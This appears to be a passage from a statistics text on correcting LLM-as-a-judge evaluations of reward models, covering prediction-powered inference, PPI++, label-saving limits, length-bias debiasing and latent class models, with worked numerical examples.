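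A judge's error rates measured on one system's answers may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the uncorrected results from two judges showed it about 12 points behind. Correcting with the same error rates for both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero.

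The judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. One judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 when verdicts carry no information, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval for the gap between the models then ran from −64 to +53 points.

Checking first whether the error rates differ is sensible but doesn't always prevent the problem. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference between the judges' error rates on the two models. Although the models were almost equally accurate, the inversion with shared rates still put Gemma 9 points behind with one judge and 6 with the other, and both intervals again excluded zero.

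### Subtracting the average gap

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs no separate estimate of the judge's error rates. The evaluator has the judge assess a large set of cases, has experts label a small random sample from the same source, and calculates

estimate = judge's average on the large set − average of (judge − expert) on the labelled sample

Suppose a judge agrees with a reward model on 78% of 10,000 pairs of answers. On another 200 pairs with expert labels, the judge agrees with the reward model on 79%, while the experts agree with it on 72%. The judge's labels overstate the reward model's accuracy by 7 points on these pairs, so the estimated ranking accuracy is 78 − 7, or 71%.

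How precise this is depends on how often the judge and the experts differ. If they differ on 15% of the labelled pairs, the counts are:

| | Experts agree with the reward model | Experts disagree with it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with the reward model | 136 | 22 |
| Judge disagrees with it | 8 | 34 |

For each pair, the gap is 1, 0 or −1, with an average of 0.07 and a variance of 0.15 − 0.07², or 0.145. The standard error of the estimate is

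√(0.78 × 0.22 / 10,000 + 0.145 / 200) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 points. The expert labels alone would give 72% with a standard error of 3.2 points. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled pairs, so having the judge assess a million pairs instead of 10,000 would barely help.

The method doesn't assume anything about why the judge errs, so it also works when the judge and a reward model share mistakes. In the earlier example, the reference scored learned reward A 16 points too low and B 20 points too high. A labelled sample would reveal both gaps, and after subtracting them, A would rank first again. The evaluator needs to estimate a separate gap for each reward model, but can use the same expert labels for all of them if the reward models score the same pairs.

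PPI corrects the judge's average towards the experts', so any expert mistakes remain in the result. It also requires the labelled cases to be a random sample.

### Giving the judge less weight

Plain PPI relies fully on the judge's verdicts, and a poor judge can make the estimate less precise than the expert labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

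estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labelled sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives plain PPI, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the experts'. In the example it is about 0.66, which gives an estimate of 71.3% and lowers the standard error to 2.5 points. With this weight, the 200 expert labels give about the same precision as 314 would without the judge.

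Another way to reach nearly the same estimate is to use the judge's verdicts to predict the experts'. When the judge agrees with the reward model, the experts also agree with it 86% of the time (136 of 158). When the judge disagrees with the reward model, the experts agree with it 19% of the time (8 of 42). The judge agrees with the reward model on 78% of the 10,000 pairs, so the estimate is 0.78 × 86% + 0.22 × 19%, or 71.3%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no labels, the two approaches are equally precise in large samples and that no comparable method is more precise.

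They also prove that PPI is more precise than inverting error rates estimated from the same labels. In the example, inversion gives 70.2% with a standard error of about 4.2 points, which is less precise than ignoring the judge. Inversion uses the experts' labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It discards their direct evidence about the reward model, which is that the experts agreed with it on 72% of the pairs.

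Fiedler's comparisons favour PPI++ too. On mathematics, its estimates were within about 1 point of the true gap. On biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. With such poor judges, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled sample. An unrepresentative sample may therefore explain the error, especially since both judges led to almost the same estimate.

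### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such correction can save. They consider methods that give unbiased estimates from randomly chosen labels and treat the judge as a black box. With yes-or-no verdicts, these methods can make each trusted label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

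labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. PPI++ reaches this limit when the judge has assessed enough cases. They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are (and at least half the time). Each label is then worth at most two, so the evaluator still needs at least half as many labels as without a judge.

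This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it evaluates. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. A useless judge that accepted every answer would also make 100 mistakes. The most informative judge with this error count flags all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones. Its verdicts narrow the search to 200 answers, but half of those are right, and only trusted labels can measure that split. Here ρ² is 0.44, so each trusted label used with the judge's verdicts is worth 1.8 labels used alone. This value approaches 2 only as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

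High agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of trusted labels needed. If 90% of a model's answers are correct, a judge that accepts 90% of them at random agrees with the truth 82% of the time and reports the correct average. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, so using them saves no labels.

Dorner and colleagues calculated how much a judge could at most reduce the number of trusted labels needed to evaluate language models of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the reduction was less than half in every case except when the strongest models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B, and it was often much smaller. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the reduction came close to half for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. With Llama-3.1-405B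 as the judge, the reduction was slightly more than half for a model that was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below half for models of similar or greater accuracy.

The limit of two doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. In the example with 200 labels, the judge is right on about 85% of the pairs and the reward model on about 72%, so the theorem allows a value above two, but the actual value is 1.57. The limit matters most for the best reward models. A reward model that matches experts on 90% of pairs is more accurate than this judge, so the judge could save at most half the labels.

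### Rules of thumb for small samples

An evaluator can estimate the benefit before paying for the labels. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of labels that an evaluation without a judge would need to be equally precise:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here *n* is the number of expert-labelled cases and *N* is the total number of cases. In his simulations, the benefit became worthwhile at a ρ² of about 0.4, where each label was worth 1.6 labels on average and at least 1.36. At 0.2, the gain could be as small as 6%, so he recommends dropping a judge below 0.2. For yes-or-no labels, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.6, and a ρ² of 0.2 to roughly 0.43. The judge in the example has a ρ² of 0.37, just below the recommended 0.4.

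For the 20,000 medical answers, a reference with a ρ² of 0.4 would make 130 randomly drawn labels as informative as about 216 labels without the reference. But the reserve oversamples dose answers, so the evaluator would have to correct each stratum separately and weight the results by stratum size.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert labels for each system compared, and his software does not report results with fewer than 15. The evaluator must keep these labels separate from those used to tune the judge. If the judge matches the experts on all 30 cases, the formula treats it as perfect, although a judge that errs on 10% of cases would also match all 30 about 4% of the time. Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases per system, one for each direction of judge error, so that the correction includes some uncertainty.

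Correcting a judge's scores with a few human labels can change a conclusion. In a simulated example, Arawjo compares two versions of a feedback tool, one of which writes more plainly and briefly. The plain version is 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but the judge scores long texts too highly, and its scores show no difference. After correction with only 15 labelled items per version, the estimated advantage is 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83, which many evaluators would have taken as proof that no correction was needed.

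### Judges with bounded error rates

The factor-of-two limit applies only to unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias in return for more precision. They choose the failure rate and the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates that together make the observed labels most probable. They restrict the judge's two rates to set ranges so that a few unusual labels can't produce implausible values.

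According to their theory, if the evaluator in the example knew both of the judge's rates exactly, the 200 expert labels would be worth about 3,900. PPI therefore uses most of the information in the labels to estimate how the judge errs.

A wrong rate, however, causes a bias that more data can't remove. In the example, the judge agrees with the reward model on 39% of the pairs the reward model gets wrong. If the evaluator assumed 34%, the estimated accuracy would be about 2.4 points too high, while the reported standard error would be only 0.7 points. When failures are rare, errors in the false-positive rate bias the estimate most. At a failure rate of 5%, they cause 19 times as much bias as equal errors in the true-positive rate.

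Shen and colleagues therefore estimate the ranges from the expert labels, so the ranges are wide when labels are few. Estimating the ranges also makes the benefit much smaller. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. Sorting cases by the judge's confidence and estimating separate rates for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest with few labels.

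The default ranges are 75% intervals, so roughly one in four won't contain the true rate. The method also uses the same labels to set the ranges and to estimate the failure rate, which the theory doesn't cover. The method is reasonable when labels are very scarce, but PPI++ is safer when there are enough labels for an acceptable standard error, because its precision doesn't depend on assumed bounds.

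### When comparisons cannot reveal a bias

Many evaluators try to remove a known bias without trusted labels. If a judge prefers long answers, they add length to the Bradley-Terry model, estimate how much the judge rewards it, and subtract that amount. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the judge's comparisons can't provide this estimate.

Suppose a judge's choices imply a score of 3 for a long answer and 2 for a short one. The long answer may be better by 1 point. Or the short answer may be better by 1 point, with the judge giving long answers a bonus of 2. Both explanations predict the same choices. In general, the judge's choices depend on

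apparent quality = quality + c × length

and any change in *c* can be cancelled by changing the quality scores. Xu and colleagues confirmed this in 48 sets of real comparisons by four judges. Every value of *c* fitted the data equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. Position bias is different, because an evaluator can show the same two answers in both orders and see whether the verdict changes.

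Software still returns a single value for *c* because it assumes that quality and length are unrelated, and so treats any part of apparent quality that varies with length as bias. This correction works when the assumption is true. In a test where padding was unrelated to correctness, it raised the share of best answers that five cheap judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. Only two of these gains were statistically significant on their own, since the other judges had too few test sets. Most of the stronger judges already found the best answers without the correction.

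When longer outputs are better, the correction removes real differences in quality. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, it reduced the share of the best summaries that were found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, the share of the top two answers that were found fell from 58% to 52%. The Nectar result is weaker evidence of harm because GPT-4 ranked the answers and may also favor length. In simulations, the correction did harm when the correlation between quality and length exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

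Evaluators can use trusted labels to decide whether to apply the correction. Xu and colleagues check the corrected and uncorrected rankings against a few trusted comparisons and keep the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten or more such comparisons, this rule never enabled a harmful correction in their tests on 60 sets of answers, although the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. But the rule was cautious. With 40 trusted comparisons, it enabled the correction in only 59% of the sets where length was a distraction.

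The evaluator can also write each answer in a short and a long version with the same content. Since the quality is the same, any preference between the two measures the effect of length. Xu and colleagues could measure *c* this way in every set they tested, without trusted labels. But someone has to check that the extra text adds nothing useful. If the long version explains a dose more clearly, the method will count the judge's preference for it as bias.

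PPI avoids this difficulty because it measures only the total gap between the judge and the experts. It can't determine how much of the gap comes from length, but an evaluator doesn't need to know that to estimate a reward model's ranking accuracy.

### Several imperfect references and no trusted labels

When nobody can supply trusted labels but several imperfect labellers are available, latent class models can estimate each labeller's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among them. These models treat the true label as a hidden (latent) variable. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene introduced a well-known version in 1979. The method needs at least three labellers, and the learned reward can be one of them.

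Take a learned reward and two judges that compare pairs of answers in random order. If two labellers make independent errors, their agreement rate *g* satisfies

2g − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. Suppose the learned reward agrees with the first judge on 74% of pairs and with the second on 66%, and the judges agree with each other on 62%. The three values of 2g − 1 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives

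(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so the learned reward's accuracy is 90%. The judges' accuracies come out at 80% and 70%. The same agreement rates would arise if the three accuracies were 10%, 20% and 30%, so the evaluator also has to assume that at least one labeller does better than chance.

Three labellers are again just enough when each has one error rate on good cases and another on bad ones. Their verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of good cases and two error rates for each labeller. Two labellers give only three numbers for five unknowns.

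The method's weak point is its assumption that the labellers err independently. Suppose the learned reward and both judges are each 80% accurate, but all three are wrong together on 10% of pairs and err independently on the rest. Any two of them then agree on 82% of pairs, and the formula overestimates each labeller's accuracy as 90%. This error is undetectable from the data because independent labellers with 90% accuracy would agree at exactly the same rate. Han and Kim's comparison of judges from three companies suggested that such shared errors are realistic.

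*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, August 2026) relaxes the assumption by requiring errors to be independent only among cases with the same true label and the same observed features, such as length, difficulty or a language model's numerical summary of the text. If all the labellers make more mistakes on long answers, the method can estimate separate error rates for long and short ones. It can't account for a shared cause of errors that the features miss, such as a false medical claim that all the models learned from the same web pages.

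The method first estimates each labeller's error rates and uses them to correct each verdict, with the same kind of inversion as the Rogan-Gladen formula. With three labellers, it then combines the corrected verdicts M₁, M₂ and M₃ as

M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

For verdicts of exactly 0 or 1, this is a majority vote. The combination gives the right average even if one labeller's estimated error rates are wrong, provided the other two labellers' rates are right and the errors are independent, so it does not protect against shared mistakes.

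Using more labellers can improve precision, but adding one whose verdicts are barely better than chance can reduce it. Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families and randomly varying the prompts to make independence more plausible. A fourth labeller also makes the independence assumption testable, because there are then more observed patterns than unknowns. Egami and Shin report good results in a validation study where independence held only approximately.

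Passing that test doesn't show that the hidden variable is the one the evaluator cares about. Four labellers that each tend to pick the longer answer and make independent errors would pass, and the latent class model would then estimate how accurately they detect length. A small expert-labelled sample can reveal this mistake. For example, if the latent class model estimates a reward model's accuracy at 90% but the reward model matches the experts on 80 of 100 random pairs, the two figures conflict, because the margin of error on the expert comparison is about 8 points.
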